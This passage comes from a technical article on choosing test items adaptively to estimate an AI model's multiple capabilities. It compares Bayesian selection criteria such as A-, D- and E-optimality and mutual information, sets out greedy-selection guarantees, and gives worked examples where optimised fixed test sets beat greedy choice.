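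The last two rows average over the whole prior instead of using p at its mean. The ranking stays the same, but the gains are smaller. The approximation overestimates the gains most for A and C because p(1 − p) is at its maximum for these items at the prior mean, but lower for the many models under the prior that are well above or below the items' level. The error shrinks as the posterior narrows, so the approximation is least reliable for the first few items.

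In the normal approximation, Σ_new does not depend on whether the answer was right. The answer affects later choices only by moving the estimate, which changes p(1 − p) for the remaining items. A right answer to C raises both estimates by about 0.44, which makes item B easier still, with p = 0.89. B would then lower the summed variance by 0.094, compared with 0.181 for A. A wrong answer lowers both estimates by the same amount, which makes B harder, with p = 0.67. B would then lower the summed variance by 0.178, almost as much as the 0.181 for A. If p(1 − p) were the same at every ability, the answers would never affect the choice, and the greedy adaptive test would give every model the same items in the same order.

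### Criteria based on the whole posterior

The information matrix uses p only at the current ability estimate, which may be far from the truth early in the test. Consider two items for a single ability, both with difficulty 0 and with discriminations of 3 and 1. If the current estimate is 0, the steeper item seems nine times as informative, at 2.25 against 0.25. If the model's true ability is 1.5, the steeper item is less informative, at 0.10 against 0.15. Averaging over the posterior makes this mistake less likely.

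**Mutual information** is the expected fall in entropy, calculated without assuming a normal posterior. It applies Lindley's measure to a single item. For an item marked right or wrong, it equals

h(average p) − average of h(p),

where both averages run over the posterior and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a result with probability p. The first term is the evaluator's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain even if θ were known. For item C the terms are 0.693 and 0.488, which gives the 0.205 in the table. An item that every model solves with probability one half has the same value in both terms, so its mutual information is zero. Mutual information suits an evaluator who wants to learn as much as possible about the whole capability vector. For a few wanted abilities, the evaluator can calculate the fall in the entropy of those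 abilities alone.

Li and colleagues also test a simpler rule that chooses the item whose success probability varies most across the posterior. Like mutual information, this rule does not count randomness that would remain even if θ were known.

Other rules use the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, which measures how easily data from one probability distribution can be told apart from data from another. For an item, it compares the answers expected at the current estimate, with success probability p̂, with those expected at some other θ, with success probability p:

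KL = p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

The usual rule averages this divergence over the posterior and chooses the item with the largest average, which is the item that would best distinguish the current estimate from other plausible values of θ. The rule suits the beginning of a test because the divergence can compare values that are far apart. Wang (2012), in *Kullback-Leibler Information and Its Applications in Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Testing*, shows that the Fisher information matrix is the curvature of this divergence at the current estimate, so the two kinds of information are closely related for nearby values.

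The result depends on how the evaluator weights the values of θ. Wang proves that if all values within a small circle around the estimate count equally, the average is proportional to the trace of the information matrix. With this weighting, the evaluator would choose item A in the worked step. If the evaluator weights by the correlated posterior instead, the average is approximately ½ w aᵀΣa, which gives the same ranking as D-optimality, with C first.

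Another version, which Li and colleagues call Max Pos, chooses the item expected to change the posterior most, as measured by the divergence from the current posterior to the next one. Reversing the direction of the divergence and averaging over the two possible answers gives mutual information.

### Computing the posterior

All of these criteria need some representation of the posterior. The most direct is a grid of possible capability vectors, and the evaluator updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every answer. A grid handles posteriors of any shape, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of capabilities. With 21 values per capability, the grid has 441 points for two capabilities, 9,261 for three and about 86 million for six. Scoring 500 items takes about 4.6 million probability calculations with three capabilities, which a computer does quickly, and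 43 billion with six.

The points need not form a regular grid. Wang and colleagues treat a survey respondent as one of a finite list of personas. A language model supplies each persona's answer probabilities in advance. The update works the same way, and the computation it takes depends on the number of personas, not the number of traits they differ in. But if the list is too short or too uniform, it may contain no one similar to the respondent.

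The normal approximation stores only an average for each capability and the covariance matrix. The number of multiplications needed to score an item grows roughly with the square of the number of capabilities, from about 36 for six capabilities to 1,225 for 35. With many capabilities, this method needs by far the least computation. But the posterior can be skewed after a few right-or-wrong answers, and the worked step showed how much the approximation can overstate the gain from the first item.

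Sampling represents the posterior with a few thousand random draws. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces each draw from the one before, so the evaluator must discard the early draws and check that the chain has settled. Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing the logistic function with the normal cumulative distribution function, a curve of nearly the same shape. With a normal prior, the posterior is then exactly a unified skew-normal distribution. Each draw combines a normal vector, with one number per capability, and a truncated normal vector, with one number per answered item. The draws are independent, so a computer can produce them in parallel. Extra capabilities add little computation, and Li and colleagues consider the method efficient for tests of up to about 1,000 items.

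Looking one step ahead could still be slow, because every candidate item has two possible answers and each leads to a different posterior. Choosing the first item from a bank of 500 would involve 1,000 posteriors. Li and colleagues instead sample abilities only from the current posterior and reweight the draws. To represent a right answer, they weight each draw by the probability p that an AI with those abilities would solve the item. For a wrong answer, they use 1 − p. They do this to speed up the calculation of mutual information, but the same weights also give the expected posterior variances. Random error in the draws may still decide between two items with nearly equal scores.

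The time spent computing the next item matters less when the items themselves take longer. Wang calls the integrals in the Kullback–Leibler rules extremely time-consuming and proposes a simpler index for tests that must respond in real time. An AI evaluation can tolerate slower selection. The 519-question benchmark that She and Lin describe takes about 21 seconds per question, so spending one second on each selection would add about 5% to the running time.

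### How the criteria compare

Mulder and van der Linden compared the covariance criteria by simulation. Their bank had 200 items measuring two abilities, and many of the items could be answered correctly by guessing. Each test began with five fixed items, and the criterion then chose 30 more. They ran 900 tests per criterion, 100 for each of nine ability combinations, and estimated abilities by maximum likelihood, without a prior. They also tested E-optimality, which is meant to reduce uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest.

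| Selection rule | Squared error, ability 1 | Squared error, ability 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.911 | 0.868 | 1.779 |
| D-optimality | 0.432 | 0.454 | 0.886 |
| A-optimality | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.868 |
| E-optimality | 1.273 | 0.892 | 2.165 |
| D_s-optimality, only ability 1 wanted | 0.383 | 0.525 | 0.908 |

A- and D-optimality halved the error of random selection. Mulder and van der Linden conclude that A-optimality was slightly more accurate, but the 2% difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 900 tests per rule. Both criteria mostly chose items that measured a single ability. This agrees with the worked step, where the single-ability item A would have been chosen if the prior had not linked the capabilities. Segall's form of D-optimality includes such a prior, and *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* uses the corresponding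 form of A-optimality.

E-optimality did worse than random selection. Suppose two abilities are equally well estimated and their errors are uncorrelated. An item that loads equally on both gives information about their sum but none about their difference. The uncertainty about the difference is then as large as the greatest uncertainty was before, so E-optimality gives the item no value, even though it would lower the variance of both estimates. Mulder and van der Linden advise against using E-optimality.

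In an item bank with many combinations of loadings, matching the criterion to the purpose brought a modest gain. When only the first ability mattered, D_s-optimality lowered its error by 11% compared with D-optimality but raised the error on the second. When only the average of the two abilities mattered, c-optimality had a squared error of 0.033, against 0.036 for D-optimality and 0.048 for A-optimality. Mulder and van der Linden warn that the ability of interest may still have the larger error if few items load strongly on it.

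*Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wang and Chang, 2011) compared D-optimality with three criteria that use more of the posterior: mutual information, a Kullback–Leibler index and an entropy measure. Mutual information was the most accurate overall and had the smallest error over most of the ability range. Kuang's seminar notes in *xiaoxue‘s review* describe the main simulation as 25-item tests of two abilities from a bank of 450 items. According to these notes, D-optimality and the entropy measure came next, and the Kullback–Leibler index had large errors over more of the range. Mutual information plausibly has an advantage in such short tests, where a single-point estimate is often wrong.

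Mutual information was also the best of the one-step rules Li and colleagues tried on their bank of 57 cognitive items. It needed 12.6 items on average to reduce the variance of the general ability from 1 to 0.16. Their rule counts information about all six abilities, so a version restricted to the general ability might need fewer items.

Neither Mulder and van der Linden nor Wang and Chang compared A-optimality with mutual information. The most direct way to minimize posterior error is to choose the item with the smallest expected sum of variances, calculated from the full posterior. The normal approximation is a reasonable substitute when there are too many capabilities for a grid and sampling is too slow.

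## When one-step-ahead choice is close to the best possible

The main advantage of an adaptive test is matching item difficulty to the AI model. An item the model has a 50% chance of solving gives 2.8 times as much information as one with the same loadings that it has a 90% chance of solving, because the weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Greedy selection finds well-matched items without planning ahead, so it often comes close to the best adaptive policy.

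### How much difficulty matching can gain

A fixed test set has to cover every level that the model might plausibly have. Suppose each item loads 1 on a single ability, and the evaluator spreads the difficulties evenly over a range of W units. The area under the curve of p(1 − p) against difficulty is exactly 1, so the average weight of an item is about 1/W for a model well inside the range. For a model in the middle, the exact values are:

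| Range of difficulties | Average weight in the fixed set | Information with perfect matching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.19 | 1.3 times as much |
| 8 units | 0.12 | 2.1 times as much |
| 12 units | 0.08 | 3.0 times as much |

If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a range of 4 units covers about 95% of models, and matching item difficulty to the model's level gains little. With a standard deviation of 3, the range has to be 12 units and the possible gain is threefold. The actual gain is smaller, because an adaptive test has to estimate the model's level before it can match items to it. Steeper items have a similar effect to a wider prior, because doubling the loadings doubles the range that the difficulties must cover. There is also little to gain if the items all have similar difficulties, or if the evaluator already knows the model's level well enough to put matched items in a fixed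 set.

Adaptivity has no value when the answers cannot affect how informative later items will be. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) studies such a case, in which the errors are normally distributed with known size and the decision-maker can write down the best sequence of observations in advance. A task scored on a continuous scale, with the same random variation for weak and strong models, would behave this way. Right-or-wrong items come close as long as the probability of a correct answer, p, stays between about 0.3 and 0.7, where p(1 − p) is at least 0.21.

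### The 63% guarantee for fixed test sets

Evaluators often build a fixed set by repeatedly adding the item that helps most. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves a limit on how far such a set can fall short of the best possible one. The shortfall is measured in information gain F(A), the mutual information calculated for a whole set of items A.

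If the answers are independent given the whole capability vector, F is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any item e outside B,

F(A with e) − F(A) ≥ F(B with e) − F(B).

To see why, write the gain from adding e to A as

uncertainty about the answer to e, given the answers to A − uncertainty about the answer to e, given θ.

Local independence makes the second term the same for every A. On average, the first term can only fall as A grows, because more answers make the next one easier to predict.

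The guarantee holds because each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the gap in information between the current set and the best set of k items. Adding all k items of the best set would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it when added alone. The greedy choice does at least as well as that item. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always below 1/e, or 37%. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best set's information. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger constant fraction in general, unless P = NP.

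The evaluator can often prove a better guarantee for a particular item bank. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes a check that uses the leftover items. The evaluator calculates how much information each unused item would add to the finished set and sums the 40 largest values. The best set gives at most this sum plus the information from the finished set. If the finished set gives 4 nats and the 40 most useful remaining items would add 0.03 nats each, the best set gives at most 5.2 nats, so the finished set gives at least 77% as much information as the best set.

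The guarantee depends on counting information about all the abilities that affect the answers. Otherwise, an item can become more valuable after other items have been given, so returns are not always diminishing. Krause and Guestrin illustrate this with two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the third variable, but together they determine it. Nuisance abilities can have the same effect. In the earlier example with reading as a nuisance, a pure reading item does not lower the variance of reasoning at the start, but after 16 mixed items it lowers it by 0.085.

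### Why the guarantee does not cover adaptive tests

The best adaptive policy is a harder standard than the best fixed set, because it can respond to the answers. Proving the same bound against it requires diminishing returns to hold after every possible series of answers, not only on average. Golovin and Krause call this property adaptive submodularity. They prove that if an objective has this property and no item is expected to lower it, the greedy policy reaches at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves with the same number of items.

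Information about ability does not generally have this property. Suppose a model is weak with probability 0.8, strong with probability 0.1 and very strong with probability 0.1. Strong and very strong models always solve item X, weak ones never do, and only very strong models solve item Y. At the start, Y is expected to give 0.33 nats of information. After a right answer to X, Y is expected to give 0.69 nats, because the model is now equally likely to be strong or very strong. After a wrong answer, Y gives none. The average is 0.14 nats, less than at the start, so ordinary submodularity holds. But the rise after a right answer violates adaptive submodularity. Like Y, many hard items in a real bank become useful only after the model has done well.

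When gains can only fall, the evaluator can skip recomputing the gain of any item whose old gain is below the best new one. Golovin and Krause report that this shortcut made greedy selection about 4 to 40 times faster in two sensor-placement problems. In an adaptive test of ability, gains can also rise, so the shortcut could skip an item that has just become useful.

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, prove a weaker bound for objectives that are only partly adaptive submodular. The bound depends on a ratio γ, which compares the gains of single items, all calculated from the responses so far, with the gain of a whole policy made up of those items. The greedy policy reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. They bound γ for advertising and for selecting variables in a regression, but not for item response models. Since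 γ is a minimum over all possible policies, calculating it exactly for an item bank would probably be as hard as finding the best policy.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) gives a more direct result for greedy selection by mutual information when the answers are noisy. The noise is persistent, so repeating a test does not remove it. The paper proves that the greedy policy collects nearly as much information as possible in some classes of problems where the answers are independent given the target. The bound depends on the separability of the noise, which is roughly how well the observed answers still distinguish between different true results. The paper also gives examples where separability is too small and the greedy policy fails to pick informative tests. Low loadings in an item bank would plausibly cause this problem, because strong and weak models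 then have almost the same chance of success.

Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, connect near-optimality to difficulty matching. They assume that the target has a finite number of possible values and that, at every step, some test has a predicted success probability within d of one half. If the target determines the results exactly, the greedy policy needs on average at most

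H / h(½ + d)

tests to identify it. Here H is the entropy of the target, and h is the same function as in the formula for mutual information, both in bits. No policy can need fewer than H tests on average. To place a model in one of 16 equally likely levels, the minimum is therefore 4 tests. The greedy policy needs at most 4.1 if d = 0.1, and at most 8.5 even if d = 0.4.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found d values of 0.22 and 0.17 in two image-classification datasets, so the greedy policy can exceed the minimum by at most 17% and 9%, respectively. When noise reverses each result with probability ε, the bound becomes H / (h(½ + d) − h(ε)). Right-or-wrong items fit this only approximately because their noise is not constant, and even a steep item is close to a coin toss near the model's own level. Still, the result suggests that greedy selection works well if the bank has steep items at every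 level the model might have.

None of these adaptive guarantees applies when answers also depend on nuisance abilities, because the answers are then not independent given the wanted abilities alone. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. The test results depend on the patient's condition, and the condition determines the treatment. If the doctor always picks the test that gives the most information about the treatment, the result can be arbitrarily bad. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) attributes this kind of failure to complementary tests, which are worth far more together than separately.

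### Information is not squared error

A test set guaranteed to give at least 63% of the best set's information can still be much less accurate. Suppose the best set of 40 items lowers the variance of a single ability from 1 to 0.05. With a normal posterior, that is ½ log 20 = 1.5 nats of information. A set with 63% of this gives 0.95 nats and leaves a variance of 0.15, so its squared error is three times as large.

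The loss can be larger still with several capabilities. If the best set lowers each of three independent variances to 0.05, it gives 4.5 nats in total. A set that gives 63% of that, or 2.8 nats, could lower two of the variances to 0.058 and leave the third at 1. Its posterior error would be 1.12, compared with 0.15 for the best set.

The proof also does not apply directly to squared error, because posterior error need not have diminishing returns even when every ability counts toward the total. Suppose reasoning has a variance of 1, coding has an independent variance of 4, and some items measure only the sum of the two. Measuring reasoning exactly at the start lowers the total variance by 1. If the evaluator has already measured the sum exactly, both variances are 0.8, and measuring reasoning then reveals coding as well, so the total falls by 1.6. For classification problems, Chen, Hassani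 and Krause prove that greedily lowering the expected error rate can also do arbitrarily badly when tests are complementary.

These are worst cases, and greedy selection usually does much better. But the information bounds do not guarantee that a greedy test will have a small posterior error, or a smaller one than an optimised test set.

### Cases in which greedy choice is exactly optimal

One-step-ahead choice is exactly optimal when each item's value depends only on how many similar items the model has already answered. If three capabilities are uncorrelated, each has its own items, and the answers have normally distributed errors of known size, the posterior error is a sum of three terms, one per capability. Each new item for a capability lowers that capability's term by less than the previous one did, so choosing the item with the largest reduction at every step gives the best allocation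 for any test length. Liang and colleagues, who call such problems separable, prove a general version of this for the variance of a single target quantity.

*Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives another set of conditions under which greedy selection is optimal, for linear measurements with normal noise. Suppose reasoning and coding are uncorrelated, with precisions (inverse variances) of 1 and 3, and each measurement adds 1 to the precision of the ability it measures. The greedy rule measures reasoning twice, which brings both precisions to 3, and then alternates. After six measurements both equal 5, and no other allocation gives more information. The greedy rule is optimal here because a whole number of measurements closes the initial gap and the remaining four divide evenly between the two abilities. The paper also states that greedy selection is not optimal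 in general.

Complementary items are the main obstacle to one-step-ahead choice. Liang and colleagues give an example with three sources in which the best set of five observations uses the sources 4, 1 and 0 times, while the best set of six uses them 3, 2 and 1 times, so adding one observation to the best five cannot produce the best six. They also prove that such conflicts fade as observations accumulate, because the errors in the estimates of what the sources measure become almost uncorrelated, and the value of one source then hardly depends on the others. For almost all combinations of loadings, the optimal strategy eventually selects observations by looking only one step ahead. If the decision-maker chooses observations in large enough blocks, it does so from the start.

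Their bound on the necessary block size is very conservative. For three uncorrelated capabilities with variances of 1, items with a loading of 1 and a weight of 0.25, and the sum of the capabilities as the target, their formula gives blocks of 208 items. But this problem is separable, so blocks of one item are enough. More usefully, they find that greedy choice becomes optimal sooner when the prior is imprecise and not too correlated. Language model capabilities often correlate strongly, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the reasoning tasks that Kearns analysed, so a short test may end before greedy choice becomes optimal.

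The proof also assumes that the target can be recovered only by using every source. An item bank with hundreds of items for a few capabilities does not meet this condition. When the condition fails, a greedy rule based only on the target's variance can keep using the wrong source indefinitely.

### What happens in long tests

Li and Zhao avoid this problem by giving weight to every ability. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, illustrate the difficulty with two traits and three experiments that the tester can repeat. The success probabilities are

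- logistic(θ₁ − 0.1) for experiment 1,
- logistic(θ₂) for experiment 2,
- logistic(θ₁/2 + θ₂) for experiment 3.

Repeating any one experiment can't reveal both traits, so the tester must keep using at least two of the three indefinitely. To minimise squared error, the tester must also use the experiments in the right proportions, which depend on the unknown traits. If both traits are 0, the best proportions are about 48%, 39% and 13%. If θ₂ is 2 instead, experiments 2 and 3 become easy and each of their results gives less information, so the best proportions change to about 39%, 49% and 12%. A greedy rule never calculates these proportions, and it wasn't obvious that it would find them.

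Li and Zhao prove that when greedy A-optimality is combined with maximum likelihood estimates, the proportions in which it chooses experiments approach the best ones, and the squared error becomes as small as any procedure could make it. In a long test, the error is approximately a function of these proportions divided by the number of items. That function is convex, so the rule can't get stuck at a local minimum worse than the global one. Each greedy choice moves the proportions slightly towards the experiment that would help most, and the effect of early mistakes shrinks as the test goes on.

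The rule returns to neglected abilities because it uses the inverse of the information matrix. Suppose the test has collected 5 units of information on reasoning and 0.5 on coding, and each new item adds 0.25 to one of them. A reasoning item lowers the variance of the reasoning estimate from 1/5 to 1/5.25, a fall of 0.01. A coding item lowers the variance of the coding estimate from 1/0.5 to 1/0.75, a fall of 0.67. This difference grows as the test adds reasoning items without coding items, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate rule to force exploration.

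The rule can start only if the inverse exists, so Li and Zhao require a starting set whose combined information matrix covers every direction of the capability space. In their example, any two different experiments would be enough, but ten repetitions of experiment 1 would not. An evaluator who uses a prior, as in Segall's method, doesn't need such a starting set because the inverse prior covariance already covers every direction.

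Li and Zhao prove the same results for a faster rule. For A-optimality, this rule scores an item by w × the squared length of Σa, which is the numerator of the variance reduction in the previous section. In a long test the denominator is close to 1, so leaving it out makes little difference.

These results concern the long run, where many procedures become equally good. An evaluator could do as well on a long enough test by estimating θ from the first part, calculating the best proportions, and fixing all the remaining items at once. The results do not settle which procedure is better at 40 items, when the ability estimates are still rough and early choices still matter.

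### Simulated tests of thirty items

Lee and Li extend the theory to nuisance abilities and check it in simulations of a realistic test length, 30 items. They ran 500 tests per setting, each measuring two abilities. Each true ability was −1, 0 or 1, giving nine combinations. In one condition, the bank had 30 item types with 100 copies of each, so a test could include the same type repeatedly. In the other, it had 200 different items, and a test could use each only once. The table shows squared errors averaged over the nine combinations, where δ is the weight on the second ability.

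| Selection rule | Reusable types: ability 1 | Reusable types: sum | Each item once: ability 1 | Each item once: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.950 | 1.945 | 0.618 | 1.144 |
| D-optimality | 0.248 | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.351 |
| A-optimality | 0.230 | 0.461 | 0.162 | 0.316 |
| Weighted A-optimality, δ = 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.513 | 0.146 | 0.344 |
| Weighted A-optimality, δ = 0.001 | 0.192 | 0.615 | 0.143 | 0.384 |

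When types could be reused, A-optimality had an error of 0.461, less than a quarter of the 1.945 for random selection. When each item could be used only once, its error was 3.6 times smaller than that of random selection. Among the greedy rules, the one whose criterion matched the error measure did best on average, as the theory predicts for long tests.

If only the first ability matters, a small weight δ on the second is a good compromise. With each item used once, lowering δ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the error on the first ability by 10%. Lowering it further to 0.001 brought the reduction to only 12%, while the error on the second ability rose from 0.199 to 0.240. The optimality proof requires δ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover A_s-optimality, where δ is zero.

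The bank suited adaptive testing because its difficulties varied widely. Lee and Li drew them from a normal distribution, N(0, 3), so a randomly chosen item had an average weight of only about 0.15 if the 3 is a variance, or 0.11 if it is a standard deviation. Perfect difficulty matching would give 1.7 or 2.3 times as much information. This is well short of the 3.6-fold and 4.2-fold differences in error, so much of the advantage probably came from choosing items with high loadings, or with loadings that separate the two abilities. An optimised fixed test set could use those items too. Lee and Li compared the greedy rules only with each other and with random selection, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the answers.

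Their proof of optimality applies only to reusable item types. In one simulated test of 100 items, the greedy rule used only 5 of the 30 types, and four of those types each made up about the same share of the test after 30 items as after 100. This suggests that the long-run theory can be useful for tests of practical length. But the rule also depended heavily on a few kinds of item, and a real bank may contain only two or three items of the best kind. Once the model has answered them, the evaluator has to use less informative ones. For banks without reuse, Lee and Li prove that the estimates become approximately normal if the accumulated information grows steadily in every direction and its average converges. This justifies the usual standard errors, but it is not known whether greedy selection is optimal in such banks.

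## When a fixed test set beats greedy choice even though the model is right

Greedy adaptive selection uses the answers so far to choose each item, without accounting for the items that will follow. An optimised fixed test set is chosen as a whole before any answers are seen. The fixed set gives the smaller error when earlier answers help little in choosing later items, or when some items are useful only in combination. In the examples below, the item response model and the prior are exactly right, so any difference in error comes from the choice of items.

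### Scores that cannot guide the choice

Suppose each task's graded score equals a·θ plus normally distributed noise with known variance 1/τ, where τ is the score's precision. If the prior is also normal, the earlier approximation for Σ_new becomes exact, with τ in place of w. That formula does not depend on the score, so the evaluator can calculate the posterior error of any test before giving the first item.

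The remaining uncertainty is the same whatever the score on each item, and so is the best next item. The optimised test set is therefore as good as the best adaptive policy. Greedy selection also produces a fixed test set, which is at best as good as the optimised one.

Huan and Marzouk confirmed this on a problem with two experiments and one unknown quantity. The best fixed plan had an exact value of 0.783 on their objective. Their adaptive planning method, which could react to the first result, reached 0.78.

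### A general item that displaces two specific ones

Suppose two capabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the evaluator can give two of three items. Two of the items are pure: one measures θ₁ and the other θ₂, each with precision 4. The third is mixed and measures (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 with precision 4.4.

A pure item lowers the variance of its capability to 1/5 and leaves the other at 1, for a total variance of 1.2. The mixed item lowers the variance of (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 to 1/5.4 and leaves the variance of (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 at 1, for a total of 1.185. Greedy selection therefore takes the mixed item first, and adding either pure item then brings the total to 0.571. The two pure items together would give 0.400. Two of the three possible pairs include the mixed item, so a random pair averages 0.514, which is also lower than the greedy total.

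The two pure items give 4 units of information about the sum of the capabilities and 4 about the difference. The greedy pair gives 6.4 about the sum but only 2 about the difference. Its total is slightly larger, but the evaluator needs balanced information. Choosing by entropy also leads to the greedy pair. This pair provides 90% of the information that the best pair does, well above the 63% bound, but its squared error is 43% larger.

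Correlation between the capabilities makes the mixed item more attractive. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance of the sum rises to 1.6 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.4, so most of the initial uncertainty is about what the capabilities have in common. With all precisions equal to 4, the mixed item reduces the total variance from 2 to 0.616, while a pure item reduces it only to 0.912.

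| Pair of items | No correlation, mixed item has precision 4.4 | Correlation 0.6, all precisions 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed and one pure (greedy) | 0.571 | 0.431 |
| Two pure (optimised) | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| Random pair, on average | 0.514 | 0.411 |

The greedy rule would choose the mixed item first even if it were much less precise than the pure ones. At a correlation of 0.6, a precision of 1.5 is enough for the mixed item to be chosen first. The summed variance after the greedy pair is then 0.592, which is 60% more than after the two pure items. The average of the two pure items also measures the common part well, but the greedy rule doesn't account for this because it looks only one step ahead.

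### How large the loss can be

Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, proves a limit on the loss for linear scores with normal noise. Earlier guarantees for squared error concerned the reduction in error. They are weak when little error should remain: if the best set lowers the error from 1 to 0.01 and the greedy set lowers it to 0.5, the greedy set has achieved half of the possible reduction but has 50 times the error. Mussmann instead bounds the error that remains:

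greedy error / smallest possible error ≤ h + 1.58.

Here h, which Mussmann calls the maximum initial leverage, is the largest value of τ aᵀΣa for any item under the prior. That quantity measures the evaluator's initial uncertainty about an item's weighted sum relative to the noise in the item's score. In the uncorrelated example h is 4.4, so under the bound, greedy selection's error could be up to about six times the smallest error. The actual factor is 1.43.

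Mussmann also constructs a case in which the loss does grow with h. Four uncorrelated capabilities have prior variances of 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47. Four pure items each measure one capability and would lower its variance by 80%. Four mixed items each measure a combination of all the capabilities, with different patterns of plus and minus signs, very precisely, with leverage h. However precise it is, one mixed item measures only one combination, so it lowers the total variance by at most 0.71, while the first pure item lowers it by 0.80. The greedy rule picks a pure item at every step and leaves a fifth of the original variance. The four mixed items together leave only 1/(1 + h) of it. With h = 100, the greedy rule leaves about 20 times as much variance as the four mixed items.

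In this construction the greedy rule wrongly picks the pure items, so making it avoid general items would not fix the problem. But the construction depends on items with negative loadings, where being better at one capability lowers the score. Such items are unusual in capability tests, though safety tests can have them when one benchmark rewards refusals and another penalises them.

### Building the fixed set by swapping items

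An optimised test set needs a search that can undo a bad early choice. The usual method first builds a set by adding items one at a time, then improves it with swaps:

1. Start with the set that greedy addition produces, or with a random one.
2. For every item in the set and every item outside it, calculate the posterior error after exchanging the two.
3. Make the exchange that lowers the error most.
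4. Repeat until no exchange lowers the error.

In the uncorrelated example, greedy addition selects the mixed item and one pure item, with an error of 0.571. Exchanging the mixed item for the other pure one lowers the error to 0.400, and no further exchange helps.

Choosing 40 items from a bank of 500 requires comparing 40 × 460 = 18,400 exchanges in each round. With right-or-wrong items, the error also depends on the model's abilities, so the evaluator has to average it over draws from the prior. With 1,000 draws, a round takes about 18 million small matrix calculations. A computer can do this before the test, and the evaluator can reuse the finished set for every model with the same prior.

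This procedure is Fedorov's exchange method, which is decades old, though guarantees for it are recent. *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* (2020) proves that when choosing b items to measure d capabilities, the method reaches at least (b − d − 1)/b of the best value for D-optimality, which is 90% for 40 items and three capabilities. Guarantees are harder to get for A-optimality, which matches posterior error. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a proof that under A-optimality the search can stop at an arbitrarily bad set because no single exchange improves it. *A Local Search Framework* shows that the method still works well if some nearly optimal set measures every direction of the capability space about equally well. The two pure items in the example measure every direction exactly equally well.

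Swapping often changes little in practice. *Elementary Symmetric Polynomials for Optimal Experimental Design* (2017) tested the method on large pools of randomly generated experiments. Swaps replaced very few members of a greedily constructed set and improved it only marginally. Random pools contain many near-substitutes, which the three-item example lacked, so an early mistake is easy to compensate for.

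### An ability that affects the score but does not count

The loss can be much larger when a nuisance ability affects the scores. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate an ability θ with a variance of 1. Scores on some tasks also depend on a formatting skill η, which is uncorrelated with θ and has a variance of 100. Four items are available, and the evaluator can give two:

- A measures θ + η, with a noise variance of 0.01.
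- B measures η alone, with a noise variance of 0.01.
- C and D each measure θ directly, with a noise variance of 4.

A's score is precise, but the evaluator can't tell how much of it is due to formatting, so A alone lowers the variance of θ only from 1 to 0.990. B alone gives no information about θ and leaves the variance at 1. C alone lowers it to 0.8, so greedy selection picks C and then D.

| Pair of items | Remaining variance of θ |
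|---|---|
| A and B (optimised) | 0.020 |
| C and D (greedy) | 0.667 |
| A with C or D | 0.794 |
| B with C or D | 0.800 |
| Random pair, on average | 0.646 |

An evaluator who runs A and B can subtract the formatting score from the mixed score to estimate θ with a noise variance of about 0.02. The greedy pair has 34 times as much error. Even a random pair does slightly better than the greedy pair on average, because one pair in six is A and B.

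This example violates diminishing returns because item B doesn't lower the variance at the start but lowers it by 0.97 after A. Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) defines a suppressor as a variable that makes another variable appear more important once the analysis controls for it. Here, controlling for the formatting score raises the correlation between A's score and θ from 0.10 to 0.99. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) shows that the reduction in variance for a single target has diminishing returns exactly when no variable acts as a suppressor for another, and calls this a rather strong condition.

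A weaker guarantee applies when the condition fails. *Two-Sided Weak Submodularity for Matroid Constrained Optimization and Regression* (2021) cites a result that greedy selection of k predictors achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best reduction. Here γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2k predictors, which is close to zero when some predictors nearly duplicate combinations of others. The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.995, so this eigenvalue is at most 0.005, and the result guarantees only about 0.5% of the best reduction, although greedy selection actually achieves 34%.

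Swapping one test at a time does not improve the greedy set, C and D. Replacing either test with A raises the variance from 0.667 to 0.794, and replacing either with B raises it to 0.800, so the search stops immediately. Reaching A and B requires replacing both tests at once. The search ends at A and B from any of the other five starting pairs, so the evaluator should repeat it from several random starts.

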